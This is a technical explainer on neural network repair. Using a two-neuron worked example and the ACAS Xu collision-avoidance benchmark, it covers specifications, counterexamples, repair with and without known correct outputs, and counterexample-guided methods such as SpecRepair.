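# Automated repair of neural networks, with and without known correct outputs

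## What does it mean to repair a neural network?

Repairing a neural network means modifying it after training so that it meets a stated requirement it currently breaks, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. In ordinary software, an engineer who finds a bug can usually trace it to a few lines of code and rewrite them. A neural network's behaviour instead comes from thousands or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted together, and an engineer can learn very little by reading them. Repair methods therefore compute better numbers or, in some cases, extra parts to attach to the network.

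People often discover a neural network's faults only after training it. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, describe SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters and 93.6% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy is only 18% on a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and it labels one fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence. Retraining SqueezeNet takes days or weeks, the original training data may be private or lost, and the retrained network may make new mistakes. It would be better to correct the network's labels for the misclassified photographs and leave its other behavior unchanged.

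Some requirements are rules that no list of examples can fully cover. For example, a network that steers an aircraft away from other traffic should never indicate that the sky is clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. This rule applies to infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed.

### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, without loops. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to each result. The last layer often has no activation function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, written together as θ, and N(x; θ) is the network's output on input x. Most of the repair literature concerns networks that use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values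 unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active on an input if the value entering its ReLU is positive, and inactive if that value is negative.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It takes one number x between 0 and 2 and has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

> h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has seven parameters: a weight of 1 into each hidden neuron, hidden biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. When x is below 1, the second neuron receives a negative number and outputs zero, so y is x. When x is above 1, both neurons are active. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to a peak of 1 and falls back to 0.

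| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | active, equal to x | inactive, equal to 0 | y = x |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | active, equal to x | active, equal to x − 1 | y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x |

An input's activation pattern is the record of which neurons are active on that input, and a linear region is a set of inputs that share a pattern. The two rows of the table correspond to this network's two linear regions. At x = 1 the second neuron receives exactly 0 and both formulas give y = 1, so this border point can be assigned to either region. Within a region, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs zero, so the whole network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant).

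With more than one input, each region is a convex polytope instead of an interval. A convex polytope is a shape with flat faces, defined here by linear inequalities, one per neuron, specifying which side of the neuron's threshold the input lies on, as Fu and Li (2021) explain in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. The network is affine on each region, and an affine function on a bounded polytope takes its largest and smallest values at corners. Checking the corners therefore shows whether a repaired network meets a linear requirement on the whole polytope.

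The difficulty is the number of regions. A network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns. The two-neuron network has four, but only two occur for x between 0 and 2, because both neurons are inactive only when x is negative and h2 is never active without h1. A network of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. Far fewer occur in practice, but no method can check every conceivable pattern to find them.

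### Specifications and counterexamples

A specification is a formal requirement that, for every input in a set X, the network's output must lie in a set Y. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) calls one such pair of sets a property and lets a specification contain several properties, all of which must hold. For example, a specification can require that a classifier withstand small disturbances to a photograph of a stop sign. In that case, X is every image within some distance δ of the photograph, and Y is every list of scores in which "stop sign" scores at least as high as each alternative.

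For the two-neuron network, let the specification be y ≥ 0.4 for all x in [1, 2]. Here X is the interval from 1 to 2, and Y is every number from 0.4 upwards. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. On this interval y = 2 − x, so the bound holds up to x = 1.6 and fails above it. For example, x = 1.8 is a counterexample because its output is 0.2. The worst failure is at x = 2, where the output is 0, which is 0.4 below the bound. An input of 0.1 also gives an output below 0.4, but it isn't a counterexample because it lies outside X.

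Boetius and colleagues measure the size of a failure with a satisfaction function, a formula that is zero or positive exactly when the output is allowed. For this specification, y − 0.4 is one such function. Its minimum over X is −0.4, reached at x = 2, which they call the most-violating counterexample. If the minimum had been zero or more, the network would have met its specification. The specification requires only that y be at least 0.4, so it doesn't determine the correct output at x = 1.8.

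Fu and Li point out that when one input breaks a requirement that the output stay within some range, infinitely many others in the same linear region almost certainly break it too. In the two-neuron network, every input from just above 1.6 up to 2 breaks the requirement.

The literature distinguishes point repair from region repair. Point repair corrects the network on a finite list of inputs. For example, it might require an output of at least 0.4 at x = 1.8 and x = 2. The guarantee covers only those two inputs, so the repaired network might still output 0.3 at x = 1.7. Region repair corrects the network for every input in a continuous, infinite set, such as the interval [1, 2].

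Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the difference between point repair and region repair with a classifier of handwritten digits whose accuracy drops from 96.5% to 20% when fog covers the images. Point repair can use a collection of foggy digits, while region repair can use the whole line of images from a clear digit to its foggy version, which includes every thickness of fog in between.

### Two searches, over inputs and over parameters

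Verification is the older of the two problems, and repair contains it. In verification the parameters stay fixed, and the only unknown is the input:

> Given θ, does N(x; θ) lie in Y for every x in X?

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the answer is yes or to find a counterexample. For the two-neuron network it would search along one line, from x = 1 to x = 2, and could stop at x = 2. In repair, the parameters become the unknowns:

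> Find θ′ such that N(x; θ′) lies in Y for every x in X, with the cost J(θ′) as small as possible.

Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, express the difference between verification and repair in logical notation. A verification query has the form "for all x", and a repair query has the form "there exist weights such that for all x". Repairing the two-neuron network means searching a seven-dimensional space, with one dimension for each parameter, for a candidate that passes the test on the whole of [1, 2]. Testing one candidate is itself a verification problem, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. The search over parameters makes repair harder still, because each unknown weight multiplies a value that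 may depend on other unknown weights, a central point in Wurm (2026), *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*.

The cost J is needed because a useless network can easily satisfy the specification, for example by returning the same allowed output for every input. Boetius and colleagues therefore treat satisfying the specification as the primary goal and performing well on the original task as the secondary one. J can be the training loss, which measures errors on example data, or the distance between the new and old parameters. Computing the distance requires only the original network, not data, but a small distance doesn't guarantee that the repaired network still performs well.

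In the formula above, only the values in θ change, while the layers, neurons and activation functions stay as they are. This is called architecture-preserving repair. Fu and Li define the problem more loosely, as a search for any ReLU network that meets the specification. Their definition also allows architecture-changing repair, which adds or restructures parts of the network. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) sort existing methods by whether they repair points or regions and whether they preserve the architecture.

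### What makes one repair better than another

A repair method is *sound* if every network it returns as repaired meets the specification. A repair is called *provable* when there is a mathematical proof that the repaired network meets the specification. A sound method is allowed to return nothing, so it may rarely succeed.

A repair method is *complete* if it finds a repair whenever one exists in the class of changes it searches. A method that changes only the last layer may be complete for last-layer changes and still miss a repair that requires changing an earlier layer. Boetius and colleagues also apply the word to programs that search for counterexamples, where a complete search finds a counterexample whenever one exists. They call an incomplete search a falsifier. A falsifier can be much faster, but its failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

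*Minimality* means that no smaller change would repair the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur measure the change in the parameters, while Fu and Li measure it in the outputs, as the largest difference between the old and new networks anywhere in the input domain. Even in a network with two neurons, parameter changes of the same size can change the outputs by different amounts. Adding a small positive amount δ to the output weight on h2 raises y by δ(x − 1) above x = 1 and leaves it unchanged below, so the largest change is δ. Adding the same δ to the output weight on h1 raises y by δx across the whole domain, so the largest change is 2δ.

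A repair is *local* if outputs change only on or near the inputs being repaired. Fu and Li make this exact for ReLU networks by requiring that the repair leave the output unchanged on every linear region that does not touch the repaired one. Sotoudeh and Thakur want the network to behave as before on inputs dissimilar to the repaired ones, which is closer to what a user cares about, but deciding which inputs are dissimilar takes judgement. In larger networks, changing a weight in an early layer can alter outputs on inputs far from the fault, even if the change is small.

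*Drawdown* is the accuracy that a network loses on other inputs because of a repair. Tao and colleagues compute it as accuracy before the repair minus accuracy after, on a test set that shares no inputs with the repair specification. *Generalization* is the correction of similar faulty inputs that the repair did not use. They compute it as accuracy after the repair minus accuracy before, on a separate set of such inputs. If a repair of the digit classifier lowered its accuracy on clear digits from 96.5% to 95% and raised its accuracy on unused foggy digits from 20% to 60%, drawdown would be 1.5 percentage points and generalization would be 40.

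Both of these are measured on a sample. Drawdown can be zero even when answers have changed, because new errors and new successes cancel out, and it doesn't measure the repair's effect on inputs unlike those in the test set. Fu and Li's locality, in contrast, is proved for every input in the untouched regions. Their notion of generalization is also stricter than an accuracy figure, because repairing one faulty input should also correct the other faulty inputs nearby, such as those in the same linear region.

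### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Much of the work on verifying and repairing networks for safety rules uses one family of networks, built for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. "Clear of conflict" means that the aircraft can hold its course. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3.0.

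The networks were first built to save memory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the designers initially computed the collision avoidance logic by dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each possible state from the consequences that follow. This produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes, with a score for every advisory in every state. Thinning the table by a factor of 180 left 120 million states and more than 2 gigabytes, still too much for certified avionics, where a size under 120 megabytes would have been comfortable. Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, and its parameters took up 2.4 megabytes.

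That first network needed fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory. So the designers split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of two of the seven quantities that describe an encounter: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each small network takes the remaining five as its inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
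- the angle to the intruder, relative to the heading of the system's own aircraft
- the intruder's heading, relative to the same
- the speed of the system's own aircraft
- the intruder's speed

It outputs five scores, one per advisory. In the benchmark networks, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen, whereas Julian and colleagues describe choosing the one with the highest. Anyone who compares specifications from different papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

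The compression went well by the usual measures. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks had a slightly lower rate of near mid-air collisions than the table it replaced (1.451 against 1.472 per 10,000). But the earlier, single network's top advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of the table's states, or about 2.4 million states.

The table is large but finite. Between grid points it reuses the scores of the nearest one, so its advice in any situation is an entry that somebody could look up. A network computes new scores for every point in a continuous space, including points between the grid states on which it was trained, and no number of simulated encounters can rule out a bad advisory somewhere in between. Julian and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest verification as the way forward.

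Katz and colleagues, among them two of the networks' designers, built the verifier Reluplex and ran it on the 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. Two of the ten properties they wrote forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested. Another property, written for a single network, requires it to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". After about eleven hours, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input for which the network and the lookup table gave different outputs. Simulations had already suggested the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

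The property that failed most often requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample proves that a network violates its specification, but someone who knows the application still has to decide which of the two to change.

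*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ten properties and the 45 networks, with the first four properties now checked on all 45. But these networks come from an early prototype, and the ten properties constrain one advisory at a time. An aircraft follows a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the situation that produces the next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, an approach called closed-loop verification, and finds the system unsafe. A repair that makes every network satisfy all ten properties would be a real result about those networks, but it would not establish that the aircraft stay apart.

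## What changes when the correct output is not known?

A counterexample proves that a network's output on some input is unacceptable, but it may not show what the output should have been. If an ACAS Xu network gives bad advice, an engineer who has the original lookup table can read the right advisory from it, but an engineer who has only a safety rule knows just which outputs the rule allows. An input's ground-truth output is the correct output for that input, known from a label, a reference system or a demonstration. Ground truth gives a repair method a definite target for each faulty input. Without it, the method must select from the allowed outputs and may select a wrong one.

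### Repair from answers and repair from rules

Some papers define repair in terms of known correct outputs. *PRUNE* (2025), which uses repair to make networks forget selected training data, starts from a set of faulty inputs, each stored with a correct label that the repaired network must return. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault as a wrong prediction, so identifying a fault requires already knowing the correct prediction.

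Wurm defines repair without labels. Given the original parameters, a set of inputs, a set of allowed outputs and a budget k, the problem is to decide whether changing at most k parameters can bring every output for those inputs into the allowed set. Because the answer is only yes or no, any two sets of parameters that meet these conditions count equally as repairs, even if they produce different outputs.

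Fu and Li use both kinds of definition. Their point-wise repair takes faulty inputs x₁, …, x_L with correct outputs y₁, …, y_L and requires the repaired network to output exactly yᵢ on each xᵢ. Their area repair requires only that every output for a region lie in an allowed polytope. Whether ground truth is available is independent of whether the repair covers points or regions. For example, requiring the two-neuron network to output at least 0.4 at x = 1.8 and x = 2 is point repair without ground truth. A reference system that gives the right output for any input would supply ground truth for a whole region.

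Even a known label does not fully specify a classifier's output, which is a list of scores. The label "stop sign" determines only which score should be highest. To repair a misread stop sign, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires only that "stop sign" score at least as high as every alternative. Infinitely many lists of scores meet this requirement, and apart from ties they all give the right label. The important distinction is therefore whether a requirement allows only right answers or some wrong ones too.

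### A repair that changes only the output bias

The two-neuron network shows the difference most simply when the repair may change only the output bias b, which starts at 0. The output is then y = h1 − 2·h2 + b. For x between 1 and 2, this equals 2 − x + b, and its lowest value is b, at x = 2. The specification y ≥ 0.4 on [1, 2] therefore holds exactly when b ≥ 0.4, so the smallest sufficient change is +0.4.

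Now suppose that a reference system gives 0.7 as the correct output at x = 2. Only b = 0.7 produces it.

| x | Original output | Output with b = 0.4 | Output with b = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Both repairs meet the specification on the whole interval. The first is still wrong by 0.3 at x = 2, and a verifier that checks only the specification can't detect the error. Each repair also shifts every other output by as much as it shifts the faulty one, including the output at x = 0.1, which lies outside the specification, and the output at x = 1, which already met it. If those outputs were correct, the repair that is right at x = 2 introduces larger errors elsewhere.

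Having to match more known outputs can make a repair impossible. If the correct output at x = 1.8 is 0.5, matching it requires b = 0.3, but x = 2 requires b = 0.7, so no single bias works for both. Changing the output weight on h2 as well makes both outputs correct. With that weight at 0 and b = −1.3, the network outputs x − 1.3, which is 0.5 at x = 1.8 and 0.7 at x = 2. But matching the correct outputs at a few inputs doesn't guarantee that the network meets the specification elsewhere. This one outputs −0.3 at x = 1 and violates the specification everywhere from 1 up to 1.7.

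### What the ACAS Xu properties leave open

The third of the ten ACAS Xu properties is a rule that only forbids something. Katz and colleagues define it by these constraints on the inputs and the output:

When the correct output is not known, a repair can instead aim to satisfy a property that restricts which outputs are allowed. One property of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks applies to inputs where 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, and requires that "the score for COC is not the minimal score". COC stands for "clear of conflict", and the network advises the action with the lowest score. The property therefore rules out COC for these inputs but does not specify which of the other four actions is correct, so a repair may make any of them score lower than COC.

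Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, θ is the angle to the intruder and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and the two speeds are in feet per second. COC stands for "clear of conflict". The property covers encounters in which the intruder is no more than 1,800 feet ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft. Since the network gives the advisory with the lowest score, the property rules out "clear of conflict" and leaves the four turns. A network that advised a weak left turn in every such encounter would meet the property, even where the lookup table recommends a strong right.

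Some properties in the set specify more about the correct advisory than others. Property 5 requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and properties 6, 9 and 10 also name a single advisory, so each of these four gives the right answer for a whole region of inputs. Property 8 allows two advisories, and property 7 forbids both strong turns. Properties 1 and 2 restrict only the score for "clear of conflict": property 1 requires it to be at most 1500, and property 2 requires that it not be the highest. A count of repaired properties gives all ten equal weight, although repairing property 5 establishes much more about the resulting advice than repairing property 2.

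### One known label for a whole neighbourhood

Robustness properties fall between ground truth and a bare rule. As in the earlier stop-sign example, they extend the known label of one input x₀ to every input within a distance δ, although nobody has labelled those other inputs. An engineer who writes such a property assumes that a disturbance of up to δ doesn't change what the picture shows. If that assumption holds, every output the property allows is correct.

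Local robustness can be defined using either the network's own label or the true label. Katz and colleagues call a network locally robust at x₀ if it assigns the same label to x₀ and to every input within δ of it. Checking this requires no ground truth, but it is a poor goal for repair when the network mislabels x₀, because a network that gives the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood satisfies it. Cohen and Stricman also define robustness this way, but for repair they replace the network's label with the true one.

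The choice of δ determines how far from a point its label must still apply. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. Within 0.05 of one point, Reluplex found an input that received a different advisory. It proved that no such input existed within 0.1 of another point. They concluded that acceptable thresholds would have to be set for each point individually.

A δ that is too large makes a set of properties contradictory. Cohen and Stricman used four labelled points, at (10, 10), (−10, −10), (−10, 10) and (10, −10), where neighbouring corners have opposite labels. They measured distance as the sum of the differences in the two coordinates, so neighbouring corners are 20 apart. If every point had a neighbourhood with δ above 10, neighbourhoods with opposite labels would overlap, and no network could satisfy both requirements there. They repaired the network around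 (−10, −10) with δ = 8, the largest value below 10 for which they found a repair.

### Choosing an output to aim at

Retraining needs a corrected output for each faulty input. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* that making this correction normally requires a safe model as a reference, which usually doesn't exist in practice. Outside researchers face this problem even with ACAS Xu, because the lookup table exists but the original dataset is not public. In a later version of the paper, Yang and colleagues therefore sampled 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points from the networks' input space.

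Their substitute for the missing reference is the nearest allowed output. Starting from an unsafe output y, the method finds the closest point on the boundary of the unsafe set. If Δy is the step from y to that point, the new target is

> ŷ = y + (1 + α)·Δy

where α is a very small positive number that carries the target just past the boundary. The method then trains the network on the faulty input with ŷ as its answer.

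Choosing the nearest allowed output changes the old output as little as possible, but the old output was wrong. Suppose that, in an encounter covered by ACAS Xu property 3, the network gives "clear of conflict" a score of 1.0, "weak left" 1.4 and "strong right" 1.5, with the other two advisories higher. The nearest point on the boundary has "clear of conflict" and "weak left" tied at 1.2, and a slight push beyond it makes "weak left" the advisory. For this property, the nearest allowed output always replaces the forbidden advisory with the network's second-ranked one. If the lookup table recommends "strong right" there, the new advisory is allowed but still wrong. The forbidden advisory's score also remains almost equal to the new one's.

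A single change to the parameters can't always give every input its nearest allowed output. In the bias-only repair, the nearest allowed output at x = 1.8 is 0.4, but the bias that repairs x = 2 moves the output at x = 1.8 to 0.6. Fu and Li instead minimise the largest change in output over the whole linear region, but this still doesn't identify the correct output.

A repair method can penalise unsafe outputs instead of specifying correct ones. In the later version of their method, Yang and colleagues add the distance between the unsafe outputs and the safe set to the training loss, alongside a term for errors on ordinary data. Using only the safety term removes the need for training data, but then nothing in the loss discourages changes to the network's other outputs. Using both terms can leave some outputs unsafe, because training may trade safety against accuracy on ordinary data. A similar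 trade-off would occur if the bias-only repair minimised (0.4 − b)² + b², where the first term penalises the violation at x = 2 and the second penalises the change. In that case b would be 0.2, and the network would still break its specification above x = 1.8. Yang and colleagues guard against this by recomputing the unsafe inputs after each round of training and continuing until none remain or they reach a limit on the number of rounds.

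Controllers trained by reinforcement learning learn from rewards for their actions, so repair can penalise unsafe actions through the reward. This is a better-informed way to choose a replacement action than taking the nearest safe output, because the reward also measures how well each safe action performs the task.

Repair can make a network follow a rule more often while making it less accurate. *AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied DL2, a method for training networks under logical constraints, to several image classifiers. The constraint required the combined probability of certain groups of classes to be either very high or very low. On ResNet18, trained on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, the share of predictions that met the constraint rose from 90.51% to 99.81%, while accuracy fell from 92.05% to 89.89%. On the deeper ResNet34, both figures rose, the first by 9.61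 percentage points and accuracy by 0.23. Accuracy can't be measured without labels, so the constraint figures alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

The remaining option is to leave the choice to a solver. Cohen and Stricman free a few weights and pass the specification to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over, for example, real numbers have a solution. They accept any solution it finds. In the bias-only repair, b = 0.4 and b = 50 both satisfy y ≥ 0.4, and without a further objective the solver may return either. In their example with four points in the plane, Cohen and Stricman freed one weight and one bias in a network with eight neurons. The repaired network met the robustness property, but the boundary between its two classes had similarly moved a long way.

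They kept part of the old boundary by adding the original network's decisions at the four points as constraints. In later experiments they used soft constraints, which the solver may violate if necessary. Some came from the true labels of training samples and others from the original network, for example its majority vote on three sampled points in each grid cell. Constraints from the original network treat it as a reference system, which is reasonable where it was right but also preserves its errors.

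When no output is trustworthy, a system can also withhold its output. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) presents nRepair, a method that divides the inputs into partitions and tries to repair each separately, with a reported success rate of 98.46%. The paper proposes raising an alarm for any input in a partition that nRepair can't repair.

### How published classifications divide the methods

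Fu and Li sort methods into three groups by how they change the network: retraining or fine-tuning it, modifying its weights directly, and extending its architecture. Methods in the first group train on faulty inputs "and the corresponding corrected outputs", which assumes that the correct outputs are known. DeepRepair, for example, generates new training images in the style of the failures. The method of Yang and colleagues also retrains the network, but it has to generate the corrected outputs first.

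*PRUNE* and Song and colleagues use nearly the same three groups, but the boundaries between them are less clear than the names suggest. Song and colleagues put DL2 under architecture extension but describe it as a way to train with constraints. They recommend direct weight modification for simple networks because it needs no training data. Yet their example, Apricot, trains sub-models on parts of the training set and moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the sub-models that answer correctly. However, You and colleagues class Apricot as a retraining method.

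The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the word "repair" more strictly. It contrasts retraining on counterexamples with "true repair", such as provably minimal changes that make a network satisfy given requirements. Ma and colleagues similarly distinguish heuristic from provable methods. Heuristic methods such as Arachne look for the weights most responsible for the failures and adjust them without a guarantee. Five of the six heuristic methods that Ma and colleagues compare need extra data, but none of the four provable methods does. However, the proof covers only the specification, so the two-neuron network with b = 0.4 is provably repaired but still wrong at x = 2 if the correct output there is 0.7.

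You et al. sort 36 methods by the part of the network each treats as faulty, which is the whole model for 11, layers for 11 and neurons for 14. This helps in deciding where to intervene, but it groups together methods that need very different information to begin a repair. The model-level group contains both DeepRepair, which needs labelled failures, and Yang et al.'s Veritex, which needs only a safety property. The layer-level group also mixes methods that preserve the architecture with methods that add to it.

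The classification that comes closest to dividing repair methods by whether the correct output is known covers controllers, which are networks that choose a machine's actions. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, separate repair without demonstrations, which is guided by a formal specification, from repair with demonstrations, in which the network learns to imitate a safe controller. Their third category, shielding, leaves the network unchanged and replaces its unsafe actions at run time. They also mention a hybrid setting that combines demonstrations with a specification, so the first two categories can overlap.

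The table below compares the main methods by the information they need about the correct output, how they change the network, and whether they keep its architecture. "Either" means that a method accepts known correct outputs or a set of allowed outputs.

| Method | Knowledge of the correct output | Way of changing the network | Architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepRepair | Labels | Fine-tuning on images that resemble the failures | Kept |
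| Apricot | Labels | Moving weights towards those of successful sub-models | Kept |
| Arachne | Labels | Searching for new values for suspect weights | Kept |
| Imitation learning for controllers | Demonstrated actions | Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | Kept |
| Cohen and Stricman | One label per neighbourhood in the experiments; any suitable rule in principle | SMT solver sets a few weights | Kept |
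| Veritex (Yang and colleagues) | Allowed set only | Retraining that reduces the distance to the safe set | Kept |
| nRepair | Allowed set only | Modifying a few neurons | Separate changes for each partition of the inputs |
| PRDNN (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | Either | Linear program for one layer | Changed: activation patterns separated from values |
| REASSURE (Fu and Li) | Either | Linear program for a patch network | Changed: patch added |
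| APRNN (Tao and colleagues) | Either | Linear program for the later layers | Kept |
| ProRepair (Ma and colleagues) | Either | Repeated changes to early layers, checked by a verifier | Kept |
| ISAR (Lu and colleagues) | Rule about the machine's behaviour over time | Random search over the parameters | Kept |
| Shielding | Rule, with a fallback controller | Replacing unsafe actions at run time | Network unchanged, with an added safety step |

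## Can a network be repaired by training it on its own failures?

An engineer who finds inputs on which a network fails can add them to the training data and continue training. Gradient descent, which usually trains the network in the first place, adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, and it works just as well when the loss measures failures. But training reduces errors only on the inputs it uses, whereas a specification applies to every input in a set. Methods of this kind therefore differ mainly in how they search for failures and whether they prove that none remain.

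### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Adversarial training generates such inputs and trains the network to give them the original label. For each labelled image x, an attack algorithm looks for a small change δ, at most ε per pixel, that makes the loss as large as possible. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss at x + δ:

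> Minimise over θ the sum, over all labelled images x, of: max over |δ| ≤ ε of Loss(N(x + δ; θ), label of x)

The fast gradient sign method, one of the first attack algorithms, computes how the loss changes with each pixel and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The Basic Iterative Method does this repeatedly in smaller steps.

Adversarial training needs labels, so it has no target to train towards when the failure is a violation of a rule such as ACAS Xu property 3.

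Retraining a network on failures found by an attack doesn't prove that no failures remain. The attack climbs from a starting point to a nearby peak of the loss and can miss a higher peak elsewhere. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* points out that attackers who adapt their method to the retrained network often succeed again.

### The loop of search, retraining and verification

Counterexample-guided repair replaces the label with the specification and adds a verifier. Boetius and colleagues describe its general form:

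1. Start with an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Find parameters that minimise the cost J while meeting the specification on every input in the list.
3. Search the whole input set X for the input that violates the specification most.
4. If no input violates it, stop. Otherwise add the new counterexample to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is point repair because it works on a finite list of inputs. The result becomes region repair once the verifier finds no remaining failures in the region. No step needs a known correct output, because the satisfaction function measures how far an output is from being allowed.

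In the two-neuron network, with the specification y ≥ 0.4 on [1, 2], the worst counterexample is x = 2, where the output is 0. A suitable loss is max(0, 0.4 − y(2)). It starts at 0.4 and reaches zero when y(2) reaches 0.4. Suppose that training changes only the output layer, which consists of the weight w1 on h1, the weight w2 on h2 and the bias b. At x = 2 the hidden neurons output h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so

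> y(2) = 2·w1 + w2 + b

The gradient of y(2) with respect to (w1, w2, b) is therefore (2, 1, 1). With a step size of 0.05, one step of gradient descent adds 0.1 to w1 and 0.05 to each of w2 and b, which raises y(2) by 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.3.

| | w1 | w2 | b | y(0) | y(1) | y(2) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After one step | 1.1 | −1.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
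| After two steps | 1.2 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

After two steps the loss is zero and training stops. The hidden layer hasn't changed, so the network is still affine on [1, 2], and a verifier needs to check only the endpoints. The outputs there are 1.3 and 0.6, so the specification holds on the whole interval.

The repair overshoots, because an output of 0.4 at x = 2 would have been enough. A second step one third as long would have reached exactly 0.4. The repair also raises y(1) from 1 to 1.3, although that output already met the specification, and y(0) from 0 to 0.1, although the specification does not cover x = 0. If the correct output at x = 2 is 0.7, the repaired network comes within 0.1 of it, but only because of the step size that happened to be used.

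The choice of counterexample also affects how many rounds the repair takes. Suppose the search had returned x = 1.7, where the output is 0.3. One step on that input raises y(1.7) to about 0.52, which removes the counterexample, but raises y(2) only to about 0.26. The network still fails above about x = 1.84, so the loop needs another round.

### SpecRepair

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) turned this loop into a tool that repairs a network by continuing to train it. It first writes the specification as a satisfaction function. For ACAS Xu property 2, this is the highest score among the four turn advisories minus the score for "clear of conflict". The function takes the smallest value when a property joins several conditions with "and", and the largest when it joins them with "or".

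A general-purpose global optimiser then searches X for the input with the lowest value. The optimiser only needs to evaluate the network, so the search works for any architecture. The search could stop at the first negative value, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired more networks in their experiments when they continued to the minimum and trained on the most severe violation.

For retraining, each counterexample xᵢ receives a penalty weight μᵢ, which starts at 1. With f as the satisfaction function, the new loss is

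> original training loss + the sum over i of μᵢ · max(0, −f(N(xᵢ; θ)))

After each round of training, the tool checks every counterexample. It doubles the weight of each one that still fails and trains again, stopping when none fails.

A bias-only repair of the two-neuron network shows why the penalty weights have to rise. Suppose the original outputs at x = 0.5 and x = 1 are correct and serve as training data. A change of b in the output bias gives them a combined squared error of 2b², and the penalty for x = 2 is μ · max(0, 0.4 − b). With μ = 1, the sum is smallest at b = 0.25, so y(2) is 0.25 and still fails. Doubling μ to 2 moves the minimum to exactly b = 0.4. With a squared penalty, μ · (0.4 − b)², the best b would approach 0.4 as μ grows but never reach it.

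Once the counterexamples are gone, the optimiser searches again. This search is fast but can miss violations, so when it finds nothing, SpecRepair runs the verifier ERAN. If ERAN finds a counterexample, training resumes. If it proves the specification, SpecRepair returns the network as repaired. ERAN can also run out of time and return "unknown", in which case the repair fails. The guarantee therefore comes entirely from ERAN, which usually has to run only once.

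Computing the original training loss requires data. When the data are unavailable, as with ACAS Xu, SpecRepair samples inputs uniformly and uses the original network's outputs as targets, treating that network as a reference system everywhere except at the counterexamples.

### SpecRepair against other methods

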